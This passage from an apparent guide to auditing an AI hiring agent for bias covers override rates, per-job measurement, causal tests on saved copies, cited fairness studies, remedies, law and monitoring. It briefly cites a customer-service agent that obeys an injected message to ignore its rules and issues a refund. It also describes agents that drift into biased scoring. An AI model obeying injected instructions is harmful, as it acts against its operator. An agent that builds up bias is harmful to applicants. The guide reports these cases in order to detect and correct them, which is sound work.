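Each recruiter treats the groups equally, but the strict one handles most of group B. The company should change how it assigns applications, since neither recruiter needs correcting. Conversely, two recruiters' opposite prejudices can cancel out in the total.

How much reviewers differ from one another depends on the setting. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* reports that judges in Kentucky and Virginia varied tremendously in how closely they followed recommendations. At Jobindex, differences between recruiters accounted for only 2.7% of the variation in gender balance.

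The company can compare a recruiter's override rates reliably only if the recruiter has handled enough cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between override rates of 10% and 30% at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about 60 recommended candidates from each group. To detect a difference between 10% and 15%, it needs nearly 700 from each group.

A low override rate could mean that the advice is good or that the recruiter approves everything the agent recommends. To find out which, the company can hide the advice for a random selection of applications. If recruiters select applicants from each group at the same rate without the advice but at different rates with it, they are following the agent's bias. To check whether recruiters are gradually learning that bias, the company can ask them to record their own view of some applications before the advice appears, and see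 whether a gap between groups grows over several months. It can compare the results with those of recruiters who don't use the agent, since the mix of applicants may also change.

Unequal override rates can be justified. For example, the agent might overrate some applicants from group B because it cannot tell that their forklift licences have expired. The company can check by giving a sample of recommended applications, both accepted and rejected, to a second recruiter who sees neither the names nor the first decision. If the second recruiter would accept most of the rejected applicants from group B but few of those from group A, the first recruiter was probably holding group B to a stricter standard.

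## Finding out which cause is at work

The earlier checks can leave a company with several possible causes. Its metric may be a poor proxy, its recruiters may reject more people from group B, and its agent may have seen too few results from group B. Reading the agent's logs is an unreliable way to tell which cause is at work. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that obeys a message to ignore its rules and issues a refund. The log shows the refund, but the agent went wrong a step earlier, when it decided to pay. On a benchmark of failed tasks, the best attempts to identify the responsible step were right only about 14% of the time. Changing one step and seeing whether the outcome changes is more reliable.

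The same approach works for bias, but the company first has to measure the gap properly.

### Measuring each job separately

Suppose the logistics company uses its agent to hire office staff as well as drivers, and gets these results:

| Job | Group A recommended | Group B recommended | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forklift driver | 60 of 100 (60%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 0.5 for group B |
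| Office worker | 30 of 100 (30%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 0.5 for group A |
| Both jobs | 90 of 200 (45%) | 90 of 200 (45%) | 1 |

The combined figures look perfectly equal, although the agent recommends one group half as often as the other for each job.

Pooling also hid disparities in real hiring records. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 3.4 million people who applied for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. A model scores how each applicant played and either recommends them or does not.

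Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. When the researchers examined each position separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 82 of the 772 positions with enough data (10.62%). These positions attracted many applicants and received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants. The researchers found adverse impact against Asian applicants in 5.32% of positions, which received 14.74% of all applications from Asian applicants.

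Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* estimates that equal recommendation rates in these positions would have put forward about 40,000 more applications from Black and Asian applicants. It also says that the tools "increase racial bias", but its data cannot show an increase because the researchers did not compare the same jobs with and without the tools.

The study shows a disparity but not its cause. Each model learned to distinguish at least 50 of an employer's current staff from random people in pymetrics' database, so past hiring could have shaped it. The games could also be a poor test of ability to do the job, or the applicants could have differed in that ability. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of ability and could not see how pymetrics developed its models or how employers used the recommendations. They note that pymetrics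 tries to remove bias from every model it builds, but rates still differed among real applicants.

### Small samples, many tests and missing data

Splitting the records by job leaves less data for each one. Bommasani and colleagues left out positions with fewer than 30 applicants who had reported their race, but even 30 is a small sample. A company needs about 170 applicants from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between selection rates of 60% and 45% at the usual 5% significance level. A job with few applicants may therefore pass the test and still have a serious gap.

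It also means running more tests, and some will give false alarms. If a company tests 100 jobs in which the agent treats everyone equally, about five will look significant by chance. The researchers dealt with this by using the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It ranks the m results from the smallest p-value to the largest, finds the last one for which

p ≤ 0.05 × rank / m,

and flags that result and everything above it in the ranking. This aims to keep false alarms to 5% of the flagged results on average. It cut the number of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants from 136 to 82. The longer list can still help someone decide where to look first.

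Missing group data is harder to deal with. About 60% of the applicants in the pymetrics records had not reported their race. The researchers therefore expect that they undercounted the positions and people affected, which seems right for the totals. But the percentages could be too high or too low if people who report their race differ from those who do not.

The logistics company originally had 200 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. Suppose only half of each group had stated their group, and the agent recommended 30 of the 100 known applicants from group A, 9 of the 50 from group B, and 39 of the 150 whose group is unknown. If all 39 belonged to group A, the true selection rates would be 34.5% for group A and 9% for group B. If all 39 belonged to group B, the rates would be 15% and 48%. Neither extreme is likely, but the company cannot rule either out from the known half alone.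 It can reduce the problem by asking all applicants to state their group when they apply and keeping the answers away from the agent and the recruiters.

### Six tests that each change one thing

Once the company has found a reliable gap, it should save a complete copy of the agent, including its memory, instructions and language model version. It also needs a copy from the agent's first week. The company can then run every test except the last on copies. Tests that compare selection rates should use the same applications each time, including some from people the agent rejected.

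The tests below run roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Test | Result that points to a cause | What the opposite result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Swap only the group label on each application | Decisions change, so the agent responds to the label | Another detail, such as the address, carries the gap |
| Reset the memory and stop the learning | The gap shrinks, so it built up during use | The model, the instructions or the goal caused it |
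| Rerun the agent with invented groups that do not differ | Gaps appear, so the agent forms stereotypes from early luck | The gap needs an existing association or biased input |
| Replace the metric with the real aim on an audited sample | The gap shrinks, so the metric is a poor proxy | The choice of metric matters little |
| Replace people's responses with randomised ones | The gap shrinks, so the agent learned from their reactions | The reactions matter little, or the agent had already learned them |
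| Make a small share of decisions at random | One group does better than its scores predict, so the agent underrates it | The scores may reflect a real difference |

A label swap shows that the agent responds to the label, but not when it learned to. If the copy of the agent from its first week responds the same way, the association was probably there from the start.

To copy the four-village design of Wu and colleagues, the company replaces everything that could reveal a real group. It should measure the gap between the highest and lowest group in each run, because the agent may favour a different group each time and averaging the runs would hide this. Some gap will always appear by chance, and it grows with the number of groups. If scores vary randomly along a bell curve, the expected gap is 2.25 times as large among six groups as between two. As with the stratification index, the company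 can shuffle the labels to estimate how large a gap to expect by chance.

When randomising people's responses, the company should shuffle the real responses among the applicants rather than toss a coin for each applicant. Coin tosses could also change the overall approval rate, and the test would then change two things at once.

The random decisions affect real people, so the company might use them to give some rejected applicants an interview and a driving test. This is the only one of the six tests that shows how applicants the agent rejected would have performed.

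A test that finds nothing may be too weak. To check, the company can plant a known bias, for instance by subtracting five points from every group B score, and see whether the test detects it.

### How many applications and how many runs

Swapping the group label on each application requires far fewer applications than comparing different people. Suppose the group A version of an application succeeds 30% of the time and the group B version 26%. Detecting that difference between separate sets of people would take nearly 2,000 applications from each group. If the swap changes the decision in 10% of cases, favouring group A in 7% and group B in 3%, about 490 applications, each tested in both versions, would be enough.

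For tests in which the agent learns, the number of runs matters more, because chance events early in a run affect its result. If the final ratio typically varies by 0.08 from one run to the next, the average of 20 runs has a margin of error of about 0.04. That is enough to tell 0.6 from 0.8, but not 0.60 from 0.62.

### From a measured gap to a likely cause

In the earlier example, group B's adverse impact ratio falls from 0.85 in the agent's first week to 0.60 six months later. The company randomly samples 500 recent forklift applications from each group. The following results are invented.

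| Version of the agent | Group B's ratio |
|---|---|
| Current agent | 0.60 |
| Current agent, with only the names swapped | 0.96 |
| Current agent, with its memory emptied | 0.61 |
| First-week copy | 0.85 |
| First-week copy, retrained on driving-test results | 0.94 |
| First-week copy, after relearning from the real six months | 0.61 |
| The same, with recruiters' responses shuffled | 0.81 |

The names make little difference. The company then gives each application either a nearby or a distant address, and the agent recommends 29% of those with nearby addresses and 19% of those with distant ones. So the agent is marking people down for living across town, which affects group B most.

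On the same applications, the first-week copy has a ratio of 0.85 and the current agent has a ratio of 0.60, so a change in the applicants cannot explain the fall. Emptying the memory barely raises the ratio, so the change must be in how the agent scores applicants rather than in its stored notes.

Next, the company runs the agent through 50 simulated half-years with applicants from four invented districts. The gap between the most and least favoured districts averages 7 percentage points, compared with 6 when the labels are shuffled. There is little sign that the agent forms stereotypes from luck alone.

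The last three rows separate the effect of the metric from that of the recruiters. Retraining the first-week copy on driving-test results instead of retention raises its ratio from 0.85 to 0.94, so the metric seems to explain much of the original gap. To study the later fall, the company feeds six months of records to the first-week copy again. The ratio ends at 0.61 with the real responses, which is close to what happened, and at 0.81 with shuffled responses. Most of the fall therefore seems to come from the recruiters' rejections, which the agent counted as its own mistakes.

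This replay leaves out some of the feedback, because nobody knows how the recruiter would have responded to someone the copy would have recommended but the original agent rejected. The company therefore has to give the copy the same recorded cases each week.

Finally, the company gives the driving test to 100 randomly chosen rejected applicants from each group, all with similar scores from the agent. Sixty pass from group A and 78 from group B. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 170, so the agent is very probably underrating group B. The company has good reason to examine its override logs, starting with applicants who live across town.

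### When causes act together

Changing one thing at a time can mislead when two causes have the same effect. Imagine an agent that rejects an applicant if either its learned scores or its stored notes count against them, and suppose both penalise distant addresses:

| | Notes kept | Notes cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Learned scores kept | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Learned scores reset | 0.63 | 0.90 |

Clearing the notes alone hardly changes the ratio, and neither does resetting the scores alone, so an investigator who tried only these two tests would wrongly rule out both causes. It is safer to remove every suspected cause first, then add them back one at a time. Here, adding back either cause would lower the ratio from 0.90 to just over 0.60.

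One cause can also leave its effect in another part of the agent. In *Memory Contagion* (Liu, 2026), the bias was a preference for long answers rather than for a group of people. A biased evaluator chose among four answers to each question, and the chosen answers went into a memory. A second agent with a neutral evaluator then read that memory and produced longer answers than an agent with a clean memory. Someone who replaced the biased evaluator at that point would have seen the bias continue and might have concluded that the evaluator hadn't caused it. The logistics company faced the same problem because its current agent had already learned from recruiters' real responses, so it shuffled the responses from the first week onward.

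The study was small, with 12 training tasks and six test tasks in its comparison of models. The effect appeared in an older DeepSeek model but not in a newer one or in Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Liu tested only once. A preference for answers that cite authorities did not spread in any of 15 controlled runs. It is worth checking whether a bias survives in memory, but an investigator should not assume that every bias does.

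Causes can also cancel out. Suppose a language model's response to names multiplies group B's selection rate by 1.25, while the retention metric multiplies it by 0.8, so the ratio between the two groups' rates is 1. If the company replaces the metric with a neutral one, group A's rate falls to 0.8 times group B's, and the new metric will seem to be the cause. A label swap beforehand would have revealed the effect of the names.

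### Testing again after the agent has learned

As the hiring game showed, a one-off test of separate decisions can miss a bias that builds up over time. The company therefore has to let the agent work, pausing it at intervals to repeat the same test.

Ma and colleagues used this design to study long-term memory, and their results show why the starting point is a poor guide to later bias. They measured the spread between different groups' average scores on a scale from 0 to 100. When 30% of exchanges contained a prejudiced remark, the spread for DeepSeek-V3.1 grew by 5.65 points over 80 exchanges with one memory system, but by only 2.31 and 1.72 points with two others. A company therefore has to test the whole agent, including its memory system, because a result for the language model alone may not apply.

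The researchers conclude that closed commercial models were generally more stable than open ones. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash stayed fairly level, but Claude Haiku 3, also closed, became slightly more biased than DeepSeek with one of the memory systems. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, built up less bias than larger open models, perhaps because it made less use of what it had stored. Similarly, weaker models stratified less in the hiring game.

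An interim test should also cover groups other than the one the company is worried about. When Ma and colleagues introduced prejudice about one kind of group at a time, bias about the other kinds rose in about 70% of comparisons. Remarks about age often reduced the other biases instead, possibly because they led the agent to focus on speed and efficiency. So an agent could look fairer on race or religion while becoming much less fair to older people.

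### When several models share a bias

If the gap remains after switching to another company's language model, the original model could still be the cause, because both models may have the same bias.

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) compared ten open models from different developers before and after post-training. They gave each model a vacancy and two candidates, and the model chose one to interview. They varied one candidate's name and graduation year to suggest different races, genders and ages. They counted a candidate as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the other candidate.

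The models excluded 5.6% of candidates in this way before post-training and 17.3% afterwards. If each model had chosen between candidates independently and with equal probability, the figure would have been about 1%. After post-training, the exclusion rate ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across groups. Age made the largest difference, with average rates of 20.1% for older candidates and 14.5% for younger ones. In eight of the ten models, post-training also shifted preference away from older candidates and towards younger ones.

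Models may agree because they share a bias or because they all recognise the better candidate. To separate the two, Bone and colleagues first averaged each model's choices over all versions of a candidate, which removes the effect of race, gender and age. The average correlation between models' averaged choices rose by 0.377 after post-training. The researchers then measured how each model's choices changed when only the group signals changed, and the correlation between models on these changes rose by just 0.092. Most of the new agreement was therefore unrelated to group membership. The models' choices also followed qualifications more closely after post-training.

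Post-training widened the gap between the most and least excluded groups from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points, which the researchers describe as worse inequality. But relative inequality fell, because the most excluded group went from being 2.9 times as likely to be excluded as the least excluded group to 1.8 times as likely. These figures may not apply to a commercial hiring agent, since the largest model had 35 billion parameters and the candidates had short profiles rather than full CVs. The shared age bias is still a good reason to check a model against the real aim as well as against its competitors.

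Real applicants can also receive the same judgement repeatedly. In the pymetrics records, about 10% of people who applied for four positions were not recommended for any of them. The overall rejection rate was 41.8%, so if the four decisions had been independent, about 3% would have been rejected from all four. Bommasani and colleagues found more applicants rejected from every position than chance would predict, whatever number of applications they examined. This may be partly because pymetrics reused each person's game results for up to 330 days, so one poor session could count against them in several applications.

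These repeated rejections do not show whether the models shared a bias or correctly recognised that someone was unsuited to the work.

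## Choosing a remedy and watching its effect

The logistics company's tests pointed to two main causes. Retention was a poor proxy for good driving, and the agent had counted recruiters' rejections as its own mistakes. A remedy aimed at the wrong cause could make the bias worse. For example, adding more retention records from group B would only increase the agent's confidence that people who live across town tend to leave.

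| Cause | Remedy to try first | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The metric is a poor proxy | Change the metric | The new metric has its own bias |
| The instruction is vague | State the criteria that decide selection | A stated criterion excludes people needlessly |
| The agent learns only about people it selects | Select some people at random, and weight results by the chance of selection | The sample is too small to show anything |
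| Early luck made a group look worse | Make the agent explore, for example with a reward for variety | The old habit returns when the reward ends |
| People's reactions are biased | Reweight, replace or drop the signal | The agent loses useful information |
| Recruiters override the agent unevenly | Keep overrides out of the training data and review how recruiters decide | The agent improves but the final decisions do not |
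| The language model has a biased association | Remove the details that trigger it, or change the model | Other details reveal the group, or the new model has the same bias |

The company can limit the damage while it fixes the agent by switching back to the first-week copy. That copy had an adverse impact ratio of 0.85, compared with 0.60 for the current version, so the switch would undo most of the decline at once. The company would lose what the agent learned over six months, but much of that was wrong. It can then change the metric, stop treating rejections as mistakes and retrain the first-week copy.

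### When to stop the agent learning

If an agent stops learning, its own results can no longer change how it scores people. But it keeps any bias it already has, and it cannot adapt. If the city added a later bus, the agent would go on marking down people who live across town. Its decisions could still discourage people from applying.

A compromise is to let the agent learn in batches. The company could collect three months of results, train a new version and test it on a fixed set of paired applications before using it on real applicants. If the new version fails, the company keeps using the old one. This is slower than continuous learning, but a bias can't build up over hundreds of small updates that nobody checks.

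Developers already restrict agents in this way for other reasons. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who build agents, and 15 of them had limited an agent's ability to adapt, for example by giving it a predefined workflow. Twelve said that reducing risk could make an agent perform worse or be less useful. The developers also lacked reliable ways to check whether their fixes worked. The interviews covered all kinds of risk at a single company, so they don't show how often developers try to fix bias.

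### What exploration costs

Whether or not the agent keeps learning, the company needs some information about people it would normally reject. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 hires, and 90% of them succeed. The company replaces 50 of these hires with random choices from all qualified applicants, of whom 70% succeed. This reduces the expected number of successes by 50 × (0.9 − 0.7) = 10, from 900 to 890.

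In return, the company gets an estimate of how well qualified applicants do in general. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 50) = 0.065,

or 6.5 percentage points. The true rate is therefore likely to be between about 57% and 83%. That is precise enough to disprove a belief that only 40% of these applicants would succeed, but not to compare groups. With 25 random hires from each group, the gap would have to be about 25 points to stand out from chance. Halving the standard error takes four times as many random hires, which would cost 40 successes.

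Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the agent learns. If the information raises the success rate of the next 1,000 hires by one percentage point, it makes up for the 10 lost successes. Random interviews or driving tests would be cheaper than random hires. Choosing at random among applicants just below the cut-off would probably lose fewer successes, but the agent would learn nothing about people it ranks near the bottom.

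### Does exploration have to lower quality?

Random selection puts as much effort into familiar kinds of applicant as into unfamiliar ones. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) tested a more selective method, called an upper confidence bound, which ranks applicants by an optimistic estimate of their chance of success. If two applicants have the same predicted chance, the one whose prediction is less certain ranks higher.

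A simple version adds one standard error to each estimate. Suppose 30% of 400 earlier applicants with one background succeeded, and 25% of 16 with another. Their scores are 30 + 2.3 = 32.3 and 25 + 10.8 = 35.8, so the agent picks someone with the less familiar background. If it picks 100 more from that group and the group's success rate stays at 25%, the group's score falls to 29.0 and the agent goes back to the familiar background. A fixed quota would not adjust to the evidence this way.

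Li and colleagues used records from a large company hiring for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. According to MIT Sloan, the data covered nearly 90,000 applications over 40 months, and the company rejected about 95% of them at the résumé stage. The researchers compared the company's recruiters with two algorithms that chose whom to interview. Both algorithms learned from new results, but only one gave extra weight to uncertainty.

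| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share | Estimated share hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard algorithm | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 27% |

The exploring algorithm beat these recruiters on both diversity and quality, which supports Li and colleagues' conclusion that a company need not choose between the two. Compared with the standard algorithm, however, exploration seems to have led to about five fewer hires per 100 interviews. A company that already uses a good standard algorithm should expect a smaller benefit from exploration than one that relies on recruiters, and may have to accept fewer hires per interview in return.

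The hiring rates are estimates, because nobody knows how most rejected applicants would have done in an interview. The researchers gave extra weight to interviewed applicants who resembled people the company had turned away. The resulting estimates could be wrong if recruiters had noticed something missing from the data, but they had seen little beyond the résumés. The company had also assigned applications to screeners at random, and the people strict screeners let through did no better than those lenient screeners let through. So the screeners probably had no useful information beyond the data.

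A more serious limitation is that "hired" means the person received and accepted an offer, so if the interviewers were prejudiced, both algorithms learned from their prejudice. Li and colleagues had performance ratings and promotion records for only a small number of employees, and these tended to support the algorithms over a model that imitated the recruiters. The algorithms also never decided who was interviewed, so they could learn only from candidates they selected whom the company had also interviewed.

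### When equal approvals cause harm

Exploration gives people a chance without promising equal results. A more direct remedy is to require the same selection rate for every group, but this can harm the group it is meant to help. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, showed how with a model of lending. If a person with credit score x repays with probability ρ(x), a loan changes their score by an average of

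Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x)),

where c₊ is the gain from repaying and c₋ is the (negative) change from defaulting. The average change for a whole group is

Σ π(x)τ(x)Δ(x),

where π(x) is the share of the group with score x and τ(x) is the share of those people who get a loan.

Suppose repaying raises a score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. A loan then raises a person's score on average only if their chance of repaying is above 66.7%. The bank earns 1 unit from each repaid loan and loses 4 on each default, so it profits only if that chance is above 80%. Group A has 400 people, of whom 240 have a 90% chance of repaying and 160 have a 50% chance. Group B has 100 people, of whom 10 have a 90% chance, 10 have a 70% chance and 80 have a 50% chance.

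| Lending rule | Group A approved | Group B approved | Average score change in group B | Bank's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest profit | 60% | 10% | +5.25 | 125 |
| Highest profit with equal approval rates | 60% | 60% | −9.0 | 60 |
| Best for group B's scores | 60% | 20% | +6.0 | 120 |

The bank could also equalise approvals by lending to fewer people in group A, but it would give up so many profitable loans that it prefers to make bad ones in group B. Forty of the 60 loans in group B then go to people with a 50% chance of repaying, whose scores fall by an average of 37.5 points. A modest increase in lending would have helped group B, whose average score rises as long as the bank approves fewer than about 36% of the group.

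The harm is most likely when defaulting hurts borrowers badly, when few people in the group are likely to repay, and when the group is small enough that the bank would rather lend to it at a loss than turn away good customers elsewhere. It is less likely when the bank underestimates the group's ability to repay, because equal approvals then partly correct that mistake. Liu and colleagues also showed that a bank that only maximises profit will not lower a group's average score, provided that every loan it expects to profit from also raises the borrower's score on average. Equalising approvals only among people who would repay can avoid the harm in some cases but cause it in others.

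The model covers a single round of lending and assumes that rejection leaves a person's score unchanged. It also leaves out other benefits of a loan, such as a car that lets someone take a better job. Its main lesson is still useful to the logistics company, because drivers hired under a lower pass mark for group B and dismissed a month later may then find it harder to get another job.

Liu and colleagues assumed that the lender knows how its decisions affect people. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) offers a method for limiting harm when this relationship is unknown. The method requires records of a measurable outcome, such as borrowers' later savings, so a company that never follows up can't use it.

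Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) gave a more optimistic reply in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, which examines when a fairer rule can eventually benefit the lender too. They considered borderline applicants, on whom the lender expects neither a profit nor a loss. In the example above, such a person has an 80% chance of repaying and gains an average of 30 points from a loan. Lending to them costs the bank nothing now and gives it a better customer later. If fairness means doing the best for the worse-off group without approving fewer people from any group, this is enough to ensure that giving fairness some extra weight benefits both sides. If fairness means equal results, the lender may approve fewer people from the other group, so its gains from one group must also outweigh its losses from the other.

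Valdrighi and colleagues warn that an agent's accuracy can be a misleading measure of a remedy. If a lending agent's loans push people deep into debt, it can reject them with more confidence next time. Its error rate then falls because its earlier decisions left those people worse off.

### Meta's correction for advertisements

Meta has tried correction by group on a very large scale. In June 2022, the US government sued the company over housing advertisements on Facebook, alleging that Meta's delivery algorithms relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex. Meta denied wrongdoing, but under the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) it paid a penalty of $115,054 and agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System.

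The system compares the people who see an advertisement with the people who could have seen it, after weighting everyone by how many advertisements they usually see. The variance is half the sum of the differences between each group's share of the possible audience and its share of the views. If women make up 50% of the possible audience but receive 35% of the views, the variance is (0.15 + 0.15) / 2, or 15%. The system then raises or lowers the advertiser's bids to bring the audience closer to the target. Meta does not record users' race, so it estimates race from surnames and postcodes.

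The settlement set a minimum share of housing advertisements that had to stay within each limit. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) reports that from May to August 2024, 95.1% of advertisements with more than 1,000 views had a variance of 10% or less by sex, above the required 91.7%. For estimated race, the figure was 85.5%, above the required 81.0%. Guidehouse, a consultancy that Meta proposed and paid with the department's consent, calculated these results from totals Meta supplied.

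Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the correction independently in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, running 36 pairs of advertisements with and without it. Half of the pairs measured variance by race. In all 18 of these, the variance was above 10% without the correction and below 10% with it. The researchers had to estimate the target from the average audience of the corrected advertisements, which makes those advertisements look somewhat closer to the target than they may have been. Even so, the change was large and consistent.

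The correction reduced the advertisements' reach by 9.8% on average and raised the cost of reaching each person by 12%. In four of six tests of an advertisement for a hair product, fewer people saw it in both of the groups compared. This is called levelling down, which means the gap shrinks because one group loses rather than because the other gains. It was apparently avoidable, because when Imana and colleagues split the same budget equally between four groups and ran a separate campaign for each, they generally reached more people in every group than Meta's system did.

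The settlement's measure also had loopholes. It counted views rather than people, so showing an advertisement once to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced. It also counted every advertisement equally, regardless of size. The researchers calculated from data on political advertisements that leaving out the largest 19% could exempt 79% of all views, though they did not find that Meta had done this.

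Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) announced plans to extend the system to employment and credit advertisements. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair advertisement as housing, 43–44% of its audience was Black. With an employment or credit label, the figure was 55–60%, close to the 60–65% without any correction. This result comes from only one advertisement, but it suggests that the voluntary version was weaker than the court-supervised one. The Justice Department said court oversight would last until 27 June 2026. The settlement's requirements applied only during its term, so unless the court extended it, the agreement no longer requires Meta to run the system or report its results.

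### For and against correcting by group

The best argument for adjusting results by group is that the agent's scores are wrong. If drivers from group B score five points lower than equally good drivers from other groups, adding five points to their scores makes the ranking more accurate. An adjustment also works before anyone has found the cause of the error, and it keeps new results from group B coming in, which can stop a feedback loop.

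If the scores are right, the same adjustment selects people who are less likely to succeed, which may harm both them and the company. Like multiplying group B's retention figures, it also ignores differences between individuals, so it does nothing for an applicant from group A who lives across town. Many people object on principle to judging individuals by their group, even to correct an earlier wrong. Supporters of the adjustment reply that ignoring group membership leaves the earlier wrong uncorrected.

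Data cannot settle the disagreement about principle, but the company can find out whether the scores are wrong by testing a random sample of applicants. If the scores are wrong, it should usually fix the metric or the learning process for everyone and reserve group adjustments for errors it cannot fix that way. Exploration is another alternative. In Li and colleagues' study, the exploring algorithm chose better candidates than a standard algorithm with a quota for each group. Even a version that had no access to applicants' race, ethnicity or gender selected more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than recruiters did.

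### What the law requires

US law restricts both unintended disparities and some of the ways to correct them. Disparate impact remains a basis for liability under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act. An April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but applicants can still sue, and state laws may be stricter.

Since 1991, Title VII has also banned employers from adjusting scores or using different cut-offs on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Adding five points to every score from group B would probably break this rule if the groups differ by race and the agent's score counts as a test. Counting each click on group B's profiles as 1.25 clicks carries a similar risk. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out a promotion exam because of the racial pattern in its results.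 The Court required strong evidence that keeping the results would have made the city liable for disparate impact. It also accepted that an employer may consider how to design a test fairly for everyone before giving it. A company therefore takes less legal risk when it changes a metric for all future applicants than when it changes the scores of one group.

The European Union's AI Act classes most AI systems that select job applicants as high-risk. Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee, override and stop them, and stay aware of their own tendency to trust them too much. Under Article 26, employers must assign competent people to this oversight, monitor the system and keep its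 automatic logs for at least six months.

Under the original Act, these duties would apply to hiring systems from 2 August 2026. EU institutions have since moved to postpone them to 2 December 2027, so a company should check which date is in force. European equality law already applies, as the Dutch and French decisions on Facebook's job advertisements show.

### A monitoring plan

A remedy can fail gradually, so the company needs records that show when a change began. For every application, it should log the score, the chance of selection and the eventual result, as well as the agent's advice, the recruiter's decision and the applicant's group. It should also record which versions of the model, instructions and memory the agent used, and the date of every change to them.

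How often to compare groups depends on the number of applicants. If 50 people from each group apply every month and the agent treats them equally, selecting 30% of each on average, group B's ratio will fall below 0.8 in nearly one month in four. With 500 from each group, this would happen in only about one month in 90. The company should therefore combine the ratio with a significance test, and a smaller company may have to compare groups quarterly instead of monthly.

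With a 5% chance of a false alarm each month, the chance of at least one in a year is 46%. Waiting for two alarms in a row reduces this to less than 3% but delays the response to a real gap. If a real gap has a 50% chance of triggering each monthly check, the average wait is two months for one alarm and six for two in a row. The company can match its response to the strength of the evidence.

| What the company finds | What it does |
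|---|---|
| One failed check | Repeats the name and address swaps, and looks for recent changes to the agent or the recruiters |
| Two failed checks in a row | Stops the learning and returns to the last version that passed |
| A ratio below 0.6 that chance would produce less than one time in 1,000 | Pauses the agent's recommendations at once |

These thresholds are examples, and the company should set its own before it sees the results, when nobody yet has a reason to argue for a lenient one. The Meta settlement used a similar sequence. Meta had to report every four months and explain any failure, and either side could start a formal dispute after two failures in a row. While the agent is paused, recruiters make its decisions, so the company should check their selection rates too.

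The company also has to check whether the remedy has simply moved the bias, starting with the final decisions. If the agent's ratio rises from 0.6 to 0.9 while the recruiters' ratio falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the ratio for the whole process stays at 0.54. The company should also look at the selection rates themselves. If they were 30% for group A and 18% for group B, and both are now 18%, the ratio has risen to 1 without any gain for group B.

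Bias can also move to people the company was not comparing. Suppose the agent recommends 40% each of group A men and group B women, but 20% each of group A women and group B men. If the four sets are the same size, both groups and both sexes have a selection rate of 30%. The company therefore needs to compare combinations of characteristics, as well as ages, jobs and shifts. It should also keep counting how many people apply from each group.

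Other changes can make a remedy look better or worse than it is. To isolate the remedy's effect, the company can keep running the old version of the agent, hide its recommendations from recruiters and compare the two versions on the same applications. This comparison covers only the agent's recommendations. To see whether the remedy helped the people it was meant to help, the company has to follow those hired near the cut-off, including the ones who left, for long enough to learn how they got on.
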